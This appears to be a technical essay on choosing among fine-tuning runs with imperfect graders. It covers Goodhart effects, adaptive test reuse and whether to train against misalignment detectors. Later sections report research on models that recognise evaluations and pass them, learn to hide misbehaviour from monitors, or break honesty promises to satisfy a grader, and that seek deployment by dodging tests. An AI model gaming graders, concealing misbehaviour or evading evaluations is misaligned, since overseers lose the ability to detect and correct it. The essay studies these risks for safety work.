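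Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this under four conditions. Grader error must be independent of the target. The target must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail: for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error alone. Finally, the target's tail must be sufficiently lighter than the error's, so that for some p > 1

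tᵖ P(T > t) / P(E > t) → 0 as t → ∞

Under these conditions,

E[T | T + E ≥ t] → E[T] as t → ∞

Adding normally distributed luck does not change the result, because its tails are too light to matter at the extremes. The theorem is about all runs above a threshold, but it also applies to the best of n runs, because the winner's expected target is a weighted average of the expected targets among runs above each threshold. As n grows, the weight shifts to higher thresholds.

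The target gain may rise at first, but with enough runs it falls back to zero, and picking the top scorer is then no better than picking a run at random. The winner's score keeps climbing, and faster than it would with normal errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, showed that if the probability of exceeding x falls like exp(−x^θ), the expected maximum of n draws grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). It therefore grows like (ln n)^(1/2) for normal tails, where θ = 2, and like (ln n)^2 for a heavy tail with θ = 0.5.

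Kwa and colleagues also proved that, under other conditions, the expected target rises without limit as the threshold rises. This happens if the error is independent of the target and has a tail lighter than any exponential, and the target has a finite mean but no upper limit.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when the target has an upper limit, as a percentage does. Their results are for picking the best of n answers, but the same mathematics applies to picking the best of n runs.

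| Grader error | Winner's expected target as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises toward the highest possible value |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau above the average |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but more variable when the target is low | Can end below the average |

It can take a very large number of candidates for the target to return to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found that the target clearly declined whenever the error followed a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, the target was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

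A sweep also provides little evidence about what a larger sweep would select. Gui and colleagues proved that if two graders differ only in what the top fraction δ of candidates are like, the expected target values of their winners from n runs differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the target's full range. For a difference confined to the top 0.1%, this bound is 6% of the range with 64 runs and 63% with 1,000. A developer whose results improve steadily up to 64 runs therefore can't conclude that 1,000 would be better.

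Selection can fail even when the error has light tails, if the error depends on the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 for middling models and zero for very good and very bad ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scorers are all middling because only middling models can have a large positive error.

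Dependence can also reverse the usual link between heavy tails and harm. In a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, worse models tend to get larger errors, and selection drives the target toward its lowest possible value. The target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call such harm from optimization the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further optimization is merely useless.

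Little evidence shows which case applies to fine-tuning runs. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are graders trained to predict human preferences. One scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. That suggests light-tailed errors across answers, but a developer choosing among runs needs to know how errors vary across models. Averaging over 200 items reduces errors that are independent from answer to answer, but not the error from a habit that affects all of a model's answers.

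A percentage score cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because it stops at 100. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can be large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. In the running example, the average score is about 80, so a run that refuses everything and scores 100 is 5.3 standard deviations above average. Under the normal model, fewer than one run in ten million would score that high. If one run in a hundred learns to refuse everything, formulas based on that model badly understate how much of the winner's lead is grader error.

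## How sweep size, checkpoints and rounds add up

For normally distributed scores, the winner's expected lead is κ_n standard deviations, so a larger sweep helps only by raising κ_n. The top of n draws lies roughly where a single draw has a 1 in n chance of scoring higher. The tail of a normal distribution falls like exp(−x²/2), and setting that equal to 1/n gives

κ_n ≈ √(2 ln n)

The approximation is too high for small sweeps. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the true value is 1.03. It is much better at predicting what a larger sweep adds. Its slope implies that doubling a sweep raises the lead by about 0.69/√(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is within about 0.01 of the exact values.

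| Sweep doubles from | Added KL cap (nats) | Added lead (standard deviations) | Added lead (points) | Part from the target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 runs | 0.63 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| 64 to 128 runs | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 512 to 1,024 runs | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

(The last two columns use the running example, with a score standard deviation of 3.77 points.)

Each doubling adds almost the same KL divergence, but it takes twice as many extra runs as the one before and adds less to the lead. In the last row, 512 extra runs add about a fifth of a point of real safety. To raise a 64-run sweep's lead by one standard deviation, the developer would need about 1,400 runs.

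The KL divergence can also stop growing, as it does with a pass-or-fail grader. If a recipe can produce only ten distinct kinds of model, all equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however many runs the developer trains. The limit is higher if the best kind is rarer than the others.

### Candidates that resemble each other

Saving 10 checkpoints from each of the 64 runs takes far less compute than training 576 more runs. If all 640 checkpoints were independent, the KL cap would rise from 3.17 to 5.46 nats, and the expected lead from 8.8 to 11.7 points. But they aren't independent, because checkpoints from the same run share most of their training, and all runs share a starting model and a test.

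The simplest way to model this is to give every pair of candidates the same correlation ρ. Each score is then

S_i = μ + σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Z_i)

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and Z₀ and the Z_i are independent standard normal variables. Z₀ is the same for every candidate, so it moves all the scores together and has no effect on which one wins. Only the Z_i differ, so

expected lead = √(1 − ρ) κ_n σ

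The effective number of candidates, n_eff, is the number of independent candidates that would give the same expected top score:

κ_{n_eff} = √(1 − ρ) κ_n

| Correlation ρ | Expected lead of 640 candidates (standard deviations) | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.11 | 640 |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | about 380 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | about 44 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | about 4 |

For very large n, n_eff is roughly n raised to the power 1 − ρ. This approximation is too low for ordinary sweeps. With 640 candidates and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it gives 25 instead of 44.

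Shared luck has the same effect. If half the luck variance in the running example is shared by all runs, ρ is 4/14.25, or 0.28, and the 64 runs count as about 26 independent runs.

The factor √(1 − ρ) is easy to apply twice by mistake. Here σ includes the variation that all candidates in a sweep share, which shows up only when the developer repeats the whole sweep with, say, a new set of test items. The spread of scores within one sweep already excludes this shared variation, so a developer who multiplies that spread by κ_n should not also multiply by √(1 − ρ).

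Correlation reduces the lead but doesn't necessarily reduce the KL divergence. Once Z₀ is fixed, the candidates are independent, and the formula still gives 5.46 nats for 640 of them. KL divergence depends on how much more likely selection makes each model, regardless of how much the models differ. Choosing among 640 nearly identical checkpoints can therefore produce a large KL divergence and have almost no practical effect.

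Equal correlation describes checkpoints poorly, because two from the same run are usually more alike than two from different runs. Suppose instead that scores within a run have a correlation of 0.9 and scores from different runs are independent. The best of a run's ten checkpoints then leads that run's average by κ₁₀√0.1, or about 0.49 standard deviations, and the developer chooses among the best checkpoints from 64 runs. The final pick has an expected lead of about 2.75 standard deviations, the same as the best of roughly 200 independent candidates. Even at a within-run correlation of 0.99, choosing from the 640 checkpoints gives the same expected lead as choosing from about 95 independent candidates.

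So saving checkpoints can add more to the lead than doubling the number of runs. How much of the extra lead is real depends on why the checkpoints differ. If a run's quality barely changes over its last ten checkpoints but its answers to borderline items keep flipping, most of the extra lead is luck.

Researchers first studied similarity between models to explain why new test sets in image recognition showed little sign of overfitting, even though the field had reused the same test images for years. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

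At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement means that two models' luck in the choice of images has a correlation of about 0.59. Differences in luck between the models are then about 64% as large as they would be if their luck were independent.

Mania and colleagues also trained 320 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and took ten checkpoints from each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy were also much more alike than expected by chance. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models can be tested on the same 50,000 ImageNet images with every score accurate to within one percentage point. Taking similarity into account raised that number about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption about which images are easy for all models, it rose to about 100 million.

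Two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points. Fine-tuning runs may be more or less alike than these classifiers, so a developer has to measure the correlation between runs directly.

### One pool or several rounds

A developer with a budget of 320 runs can train them all from the same starting model and pick one, or train 64, pick the best, train 64 more from that winner, and so on for five rounds in total. Both plans use the same number of runs, but the possible effect of selection is very different.

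In a single pool, each further gain requires a rarer draw from the same distribution. In a new round, the distribution is centered on the last winner, so an ordinary good draw is enough to make further progress. Under ideal conditions, both the KL cap and the lead add up from round to round:

- one pool of 320: ln 320 − 319/320 = 4.8 nats, and a lead of κ₃₂₀ = 2.9 standard deviations
- five rounds of 64: 5 × 3.17 = 15.9 nats, and a lead of 5 × 2.34 = 11.7 standard deviations

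The KL caps add up because of the rule that Beirami and colleagues proved for choosing an answer block by block. But the reference point is different here, because the 15.9 nats compare the final model with one that a developer would get by training through five rounds and picking at random in each. They don't include any drift caused by the extra training itself.

Rounds matter most for properties that build up in steps. Suppose a fault needs five changes in sequence, each of which appears in one run out of 64 and raises the score enough to win its round. If the developer picks a run at random each round, the chance of getting all five is 1 in 64⁵, or about one in a billion. If the developer picks the best of 64 runs each round, the chance of getting the next change in a given round is 1 − (63/64)⁶⁴, or 63.5%, and the chance of getting all five is about 10%. If the developer instead trained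 320 separate lines through five rounds with random picks and chose the best only at the end, the chance would be at most 320/64⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

### What has to hold for gains to accumulate

The figure of 11.7 standard deviations assumes that each winner passes on its whole lead. A winner's luck does not carry over to fresh test items, so even in good conditions only the target and grader error accumulate. The running example, with fresh items in every round, gives these expected leads over the starting average, in points:

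| Part of the lead | One pool of 320 | Five rounds of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3.1 | 12.4 |
| Grader error | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Luck | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Total | 10.9 | 24.4 |

The rounds quadruple both the real gain and the grader error. If the grader gives apologetic answers higher scores, each round can start from a more apologetic model and select the most apologetic of the models trained from it.

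Further training may also erase some of a winner's gain. If a fraction a of the accumulated gain survives each new round, five rounds give 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ times the gain of one. With a = 0.5, the target gain is 4.8 points instead of 12.4, and more rounds can't raise it above 5.0. Five rounds still beat the single pool as long as at least about a fifth of the gain survives each round.

Each round also needs new runs that differ from one another and are, on average, no worse than the last winner. If the average run trained from that winner loses 2.5 points of target, the round's expected gain disappears. Hu and Tang found a strong effect of this kind in models that rewrite their own instructions. On a question-sorting task, 75 to 100% of first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, across all the settings they tested, only 4 to 39% of rewrites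 improved on the instruction they would replace, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Fine-tuning changes weights instead of instructions, but it can run into the same problem once the easy improvements are gone.

If these conditions held perfectly, very small rounds would be best. Splitting 320 runs into 160 rounds of two would give an expected lead of 160 × 0.56, or about 90 standard deviations, which no real sweep could achieve. Some training methods do use small repeated choices. *BOND* (2024) describes one that trains a model to imitate the better of two answers from a reference copy, while the reference copy slowly moves toward the trained model. This goes further than picking among finished runs because it uses the choices to update weights.

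### When variation runs out

The running example cannot gain the full 24.4 points over five rounds, because its average score starts at 80% and cannot exceed 100%. Scores must vary less as models approach the maximum. The variation can also disappear earlier, for example if all the runs converge on the same way of answering.

Suppose the standard deviations of the target and of grader error halve after each round, while that of luck stays the same. The expected target gains in the five rounds are then 2.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 points, for a total of 3.5, barely more than the 3.1 from a single pool. The shrinking gains are hard to see in the test scores, because the fifth winner still leads its round by an expected 6.6 points, almost all of it luck.

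Continuing to select after candidates stop differing in quality can make the model worse. Hu and Tang analyzed a loop in which all new candidates are equally good as one another but slightly worse than the current model. The loop scores them on fresh test items each time and replaces the current model whenever the best new score is higher. Luck often makes it higher, so true quality falls while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Testing more candidates speeds up the decline, and using more test items slows it.

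In the running example, suppose every new run is one point worse than its parent and the scores otherwise differ only by independent luck. The best of 64 runs beats the parent's score in about 97% of rounds, so the developer loses nearly a point of real safety per round. With one new run per round, that run would beat the parent's score about 40% of the time.

### Reusing the same test items

Fresh items for every round are expensive, so developers often score all rounds on the same ones. In a fixed sweep, the developer decides what to train before seeing any scores, but in the second round of an adaptive search, every candidate descends from a model that won partly because it happened to suit those 200 items. If the candidates inherit that accidental fit, scoring them on the same items cannot reveal it, and the next choice can add to it.

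If the winner's descendants do not inherit its luck, real improvements may fail to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and suggest it as one reason why the gains measured for later changes in their loops were less inflated than a model with fresh items predicted.

An adaptive search can also use the results of candidates that did not score best. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up those small agreements.

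Suppose a test has 200 hidden answers set by coin flips, so that every submission has a true accuracy of 50%. The best of 64 random lists is expected to score about 58%, and the majority vote about 62%. With 640 lists, the best is expected to score about 61% and the vote about 84%. The vote scores higher because it uses information from every list's score rather than only the highest.

In theory, error can grow much faster with the number of models compared when the comparisons are adaptive. With k models fixed in advance and m test items, the largest gap between any score and the model's true quality is on the order of √(ln k / m). With k adaptive comparisons and exact scores, it can reach the order of √(k / m), and the voting attack shows that a single adaptive step is enough for this. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) describe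 the same contrast in terms of the number of items needed for a given accuracy, which grows with ln k for fixed comparisons and in proportion to k for adaptive ones. They also give an algorithm for which this number grows only in proportion to r ln k when the search adapts r times, but it requires more than reporting plain averages.

Their approach limits what the searcher can learn about individual items. In one later method from Dwork and colleagues, the searcher gets only a confirmation if the training and held-out results are close, and otherwise gets a number with noise added.

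The Ladder also limits information, by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeating the old score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.05 allows at most about 20 improvements, however many models the searcher submits. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of (ln(km) / m)^(1/3), whatever the search strategy.

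Russo and Zou proved a bound of σ√(2I) on the winner's average inflation, and it also covers adaptive searches. The information I adds up over the steps, so the bound depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer uses only which run won each round, I is at most 5 ln 64, or 20.8 nats, after five rounds of 64 runs. The bound is then 6.4σ, compared with 2.9σ for one round. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 2.83 points, these bounds are 18 and 8 points.

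Looking at every score makes the guarantee much weaker. A score on 200 items can take 201 values, so each score can carry up to 5.3 nats of information. For 320 runs, the bound rises to about 58σ, which is useless for a percentage score.

The following rates are for the 3,200 candidates in the running example (five rounds of 640). They omit constant factors, so they show how the methods compare but do not predict actual errors.

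| How the search uses the test | Rate | 200 items (points) | 20,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed candidates | √(ln k / m) | 20 | 2.0 |
| Adaptive, only round winners used | √(r ln n / m) | 40 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive, with noise added to scores | k^(1/4) / √m | 53 | 5.3 |
| Adaptive, Ladder | (ln(km) / m)^(1/3) | 41 | 9.7 |
| Adaptive, exact scores | √(k / m) | over 100 | 40 |

(Here r is the number of rounds and n the number of candidates in each.)

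All five rates describe worst cases. The rate for fixed candidates is nearly accurate when the models are equally good and their luck is independent, but too pessimistic when the models resemble each other. Blum and Hardt proved that no scoring method can beat this rate on every problem. A search reaches the exact-score rate only if it exploits the test almost deliberately, as the voting attack does. The rates for the Ladder and for noisy scores are guarantees that hold for any search, so ordinary searches may do much better. The noisy-score rate comes from Russo and Zou and assumes normally distributed luck.

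Developers who mostly ask whether a new model clearly beats the old one are already using the test somewhat like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt offer this as one reason reused tests often hold up better than the worst case allows. In a photo-quality competition with 1,785 usable submissions, they found that the public scores mostly stayed within ordinary statistical error. A second reason is similarity between models, since the analysis by Mania and colleagues also tightens the adaptive bound when the candidates are similar enough. A third possible reason is that successful recipes can be described in a few words. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea on AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

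## Whether choosing runs is safer than training against the grader

A developer could use a grader to choose among finished runs or add its verdicts to the training objective. The choice matters most when the grader is a test for misalignment. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developer intends even when nobody is testing it, and misaligned otherwise. The best-known case for keeping such a test out of training is Matt MacDermott's March 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*.

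### MacDermott's argument

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model from a random idea, discards it if it fails, and repeats until one passes. Of every 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

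Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to game, meaning that any misaligned model that fails it has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. The penalty can then make a misaligned model pass by changing its weights slightly, without making it aligned. Almost every model passes, and the share of aligned models probably stays at 10%. That 10% is a judgment about how training would go, unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule.

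MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. If you stop strangers and ask each to translate a sentence, the first one who succeeds probably speaks French. But if you advertise the sentence and a prize in advance, you mostly meet people who have looked up the translation.

Only 18% of models pass, so a developer who retrains until one passes needs about 5.6 runs on average. This selection moves the distribution of models by ln(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats, about as much as picking the best of 14 runs. Only 0.5 nats of this shifts the balance from misaligned to aligned models. The other 1.2 nats favor models that pass over models of the same kind that fail, so selection also favors misaligned models that the test misses.

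If the budget is fixed at six runs, no model passes about 30% of the time. If the developer then releases a failing model anyway, that model has a 1.2% chance of being aligned, and the overall chance of releasing an aligned model falls from 50% to 35%.

### Weak tests and ideas that fail together

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, writes the effect of the test in terms of odds:

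odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 9 and the starting odds are 1 to 9, which gives even odds. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. MacDermott accepts this, but is arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop or train against the detector.

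Several weak tests could together provide as much evidence as a strong one. Suppose aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned models pass 45% of the time. Even if only 1% of models are aligned, a model that passes seven independent tests has a 56% chance of being aligned. The developer would need about 118 runs to find a model that passes all seven, and the tests would provide much less evidence if the graders shared a blind spot.

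The reply also points out that training ideas are not independent, since the same community proposes them and they rely on similar data and methods. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Retraining until a model passes then does not help, because some model eventually passes whether or not the ideas work, and it is aligned only 10% of the time. However, the number of failures before a pass is evidence about whether the passing model is aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for one that passes after one failure and 1.2% after two.

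Milder dependence between ideas reduces the chance that the passing model is aligned by less. If 18% of ideas work in one possible world and 2% in another, and the two worlds are equally likely, the passing model is aligned about 41% of the time. A developer should therefore record how many runs failed before one passed, and treat a long series of failures as evidence that the passing model is misaligned.

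### Training objectives already contain related graders

MacDermott's contrast assumes that training doesn't push models toward passing the test unless the developer adds the test to training. The reply is that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. For example, a developer might train with a reward model that scores cautious, polite answers highly, then choose among the runs with a judge that does the same. The judge wasn't used in training, but training rewarded the same kind of answers, so misaligned models may already pass more often than they otherwise would.

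Training on a grader can also increase the share of aligned models, for instance if it influences a model before the model is capable enough to game the test. Suppose training raises that share from 10% to 30% but cuts the test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 3. A passing model then has a 56% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% from selection alone. If training makes the test useless, it has to raise the share of aligned models to 50% to match selection.

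*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned to hide misbehavior from it, and others in which strong or varied detectors produced honest models. Some of the successes also relied on a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Training against a grader can therefore change the base rate, which MacDermott's example assumes stays the same. The post still recommends reserving some graders for evaluation, preferably ones that make different mistakes from the graders used in training.

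### From the first run to pass to the highest score

The 50% figure applies to a developer who accepts any model above a fixed pass mark. In a sweep, the developer takes the model with the highest score, which can favor a different model than a pass mark would. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation usually works by taking the highest score.

Suppose aligned runs have normally distributed scores with an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 2. A pass mark of 81.4 then passes 90% of them. Misaligned runs make up 90% of the total, and their average score is low enough that only 10% pass. The pass mark therefore works exactly as in MacDermott's example, but the result of picking the top-scoring run depends on how widely the misaligned runs' scores vary.

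| Independent runs | Misaligned SD 2 | Misaligned SD 4 | Misaligned SD 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 51% | 46% | 43% |
| 64 | 96% | 68% | 38% |
| 640 | 99.9% | 54% | 5% |
| 6,400 | nearly 100% | 26% | below 0.1% |

(Each entry is the chance that the top scorer is aligned. SD is the standard deviation of misaligned runs' scores, in points.)

When the scores of aligned and misaligned runs are equally spread out, a higher score is always stronger evidence of alignment, so picking the top scorer from a large sweep works far better than accepting the first run that passes. When misaligned runs' scores vary more, those runs make up most of the scores above some point, despite their lower average. In the last column, a run that scores 85 has a 63% chance of being aligned, but one that scores 90 has only a 13% chance. Raising the pass mark from 81.4 to 90 also cuts the chance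 that a passing model is aligned, from 50% to 4%.

This reversal happens without heavy-tailed grader error, and the factor-of-n cap gives no protection against it, because misaligned models are already common.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) analyzes a similar problem, in which candidates come from two groups and estimates of quality are noisier for one group. When fewer than half of the candidates can be selected, the rule that maximizes expected quality selects a smaller share of the noisier group. A developer can't apply that rule directly without knowing which runs are misaligned. If the developer instead fixes a moderate pass mark in advance and chooses at random among the runs that pass, the chance of alignment stays at 50% in all three columns, however many runs there are. But this gives up the 96% chance that the top scorer offers when the spreads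 are equal.

Scores might vary more among misaligned runs because there are many ways to go wrong, and the judge would easily catch some but give very high scores to others, such as refusing everything. This is only a conjecture, and if scores varied more among aligned runs, larger sweeps would favor those instead.

### When the recipes respond to the grader

MacDermott's calculation also holds only if the developer draws each new idea without regard to earlier test results. Developers usually look at why a model failed, change the recipe and try again.

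Suppose the developer patches the recipe of any failing model, and the patched version always passes. If a fraction c of the patches for misaligned models cure the problem and the rest only hide it, the final model is aligned with probability

0.10 + 0.81c

since 81% of first attempts are misaligned models that fail. If every patch is cosmetic, the result is 10%, as with training against an easily gamed test, even though the grader never contributed a gradient. About half of the patches must be real cures to match the 50% from discarding failures and drawing again. Patching is much cheaper, at about 1.8 runs instead of 5.6, so a developer with a small budget will be tempted to use it.

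*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how this could happen gradually. Developers who keep seeing bad evaluation results may start training on close substitutes for the evaluations, which teaches models to behave well in evaluations or to recognize them. The essay suggests this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Adapting to test results can help if the developer uses them to judge recipes rather than to fix individual failures. The reply to MacDermott argues that learning which ideas are bad is a better use of a good test than repeated sampling. For instance, if each recipe always produces the same kind of model and the test's mistakes are independent between seeds, a recipe that passes with two seeds has a 90% chance of being aligned. Finding such a recipe takes about 13 runs. The gain disappears if the second model passes for the same mistaken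 reason as the first.

Over many generations, selection could also favor whatever the test misses. In Eicher's simulation, models carry sets of "beliefs", each with a true value and a separate effect on an alignment test. When 10% of the starting pool came from a cluster of beliefs that were harmful but looked good on the test, about 32% of the surviving beliefs were of this kind, although some of those came from other clusters. Stronger selection mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on the outcome. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined new variation, changing tests and an improving evaluator. The distributions of beliefs were invented, so these results illustrate a possible mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in real models.

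### Models that act so as to be chosen

In the cases discussed so far, a misaligned model passed or failed because of how its training happened to turn out. A capable model might instead work out what the grader rewards and behave accordingly, even if it was never trained against that grader.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines fitness-seekers as models that aim to do well under the process that selects them, or something close to it. Some would pursue a high training reward. Others would try to make sure developers deploy them, even if that meant getting less reward.

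Developers could test for misalignment by offering a model a high reward for harmful behavior in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about reward might accept and reveal the problem, but one that seeks deployment would decline. If developers discard every model that accepts, the misaligned models that remain are more likely to be the kind that avoids detection. Redwood Research therefore concludes that keeping evaluations out of training is not enough.

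Bayes' rule still applies, but the developer may be using the wrong pass rate for misaligned models. In MacDermott's example, suppose 10% of misaligned models recognize the test and always pass, while the other misaligned models still pass 10% of the time. A passing model's chance of being aligned falls from 50% to 34%. If all misaligned models recognize the test, the chance is 9%, slightly below the base rate, because only aligned models fail. The developer would not notice this problem if they had validated the test on models that do not recognize it.

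This account is mostly argument. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that misalignment in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, but calls its own analysis of the risks speculative. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the theory leaves out how a model's goals might change through reflection, and that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training. Cheating on a coding test, for example, could come from a narrow habit rather than a general aim of pleasing graders.

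Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, and compared the copies' behavior. In one test, a model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task.

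| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers more often. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

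A model can respond to a grader's preferences without being trained on that grader's scores, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency. This weakens the case for treating a held-out grader as independent of the runs it scores, especially when those runs follow heavy reinforcement learning. The experiments did not test whether models try to be selected from a sweep or deployed. They also used documents to give models clear beliefs about the grader, whereas a model in an ordinary sweep would have to infer what the grader rewards.

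## Measurements of how much fine-tuning runs differ

The gain from picking the best run depends on how much the runs differ. Every formula for the winner's lead multiplies κ_n by a standard deviation, so picking from 64 equally good runs gains nothing. If the standard deviation is half a point, picking the best of 64 gains little more than one point.

The running example assumed that runs have standard deviations of 2 points in the target and 1.5 points in grader error, which combine to 2.5 points in the part of the score that persists on fresh items. Measured values range from a few hundredths of a point to more than 4 points, depending on the model, the test and what the developer varies between runs.

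### Separating lasting differences from luck

Two runs with different scores may be equally good. Scoring the same model several times shows how much its score varies by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this test for nine models, each with 20 random seeds for sampling its answers. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and scores varied most on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 questions. On the 30-question test, one more correct answer adds over 3 points.

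Rescoring a run on the same questions does not reveal whether it scored well because those questions happened to suit it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) showed how to estimate lasting differences between runs by scoring many runs on one test. Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. To check whether the high-scoring runs were better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points.

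Suppose that a fraction ε_i of runs get item i wrong, and that a run's mistakes on different items are independent, like separate coin flips. On m items, the scores would then have a variance of Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)/m². Any extra variance suggests that some runs do better across many items. Jordan proved that the following estimate is correct on average:

lasting variance = [m/(m − 1)] × [Var(S) − Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)/m²]

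For the image classifier, coin flips would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual standard deviation was 0.149. The estimated standard deviation of lasting differences was 0.033 points. Networks trained for 4 passes over the data instead of 64 differed far more, by 0.52 points.

A developer with only two runs can count the items on which the runs disagree. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models process, reports two runs of one recipe that scored 67.8% and 66.0% on 1,319 mathematics problems. They disagreed on 240 problems, of which the higher-scoring run got 132 right and the other got 108. If each disagreement were a coin flip, the gap would have a standard deviation of √240, or about 15 problems, so a gap of 24 is unremarkable. Under a stricter rule about answer format, the other run led by 4.1 points, so the choice between the runs would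 have depended on the scoring rule.

Jordan also applied the method to BERT, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had reported that the best of many fine-tuning runs of BERT scored substantially higher on validation data than a typical run. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and found that lasting differences between runs were small for one size and large for the other.

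| Model | Standard deviation of test scores | Standard deviation of lasting differences | Expected lasting gain from the best of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 4.5 |

(All figures are in points. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.)

The estimated gain for BERT-large is probably too high, because its training is unstable and failed runs widen the spread without improving the best runs.

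Runs that do equally well on the test may still differ elsewhere. Jordan estimated that lasting differences among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. A developer's runs may likewise differ in how safely they handle unusual requests, but the developer can't select for safer handling if the test contains only ordinary requests.

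### Changing only the seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how the seed affects safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models on each of two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions, using five seeds per setting. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over the data, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

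Part of that range is due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random. With 440 requests, this randomness gives each model's score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the highest and lowest scores among five equally harmful models would differ by up to about 4.6 points on average. The nine-point range is also the largest of many comparisons, so a typical difference between seeds was smaller.

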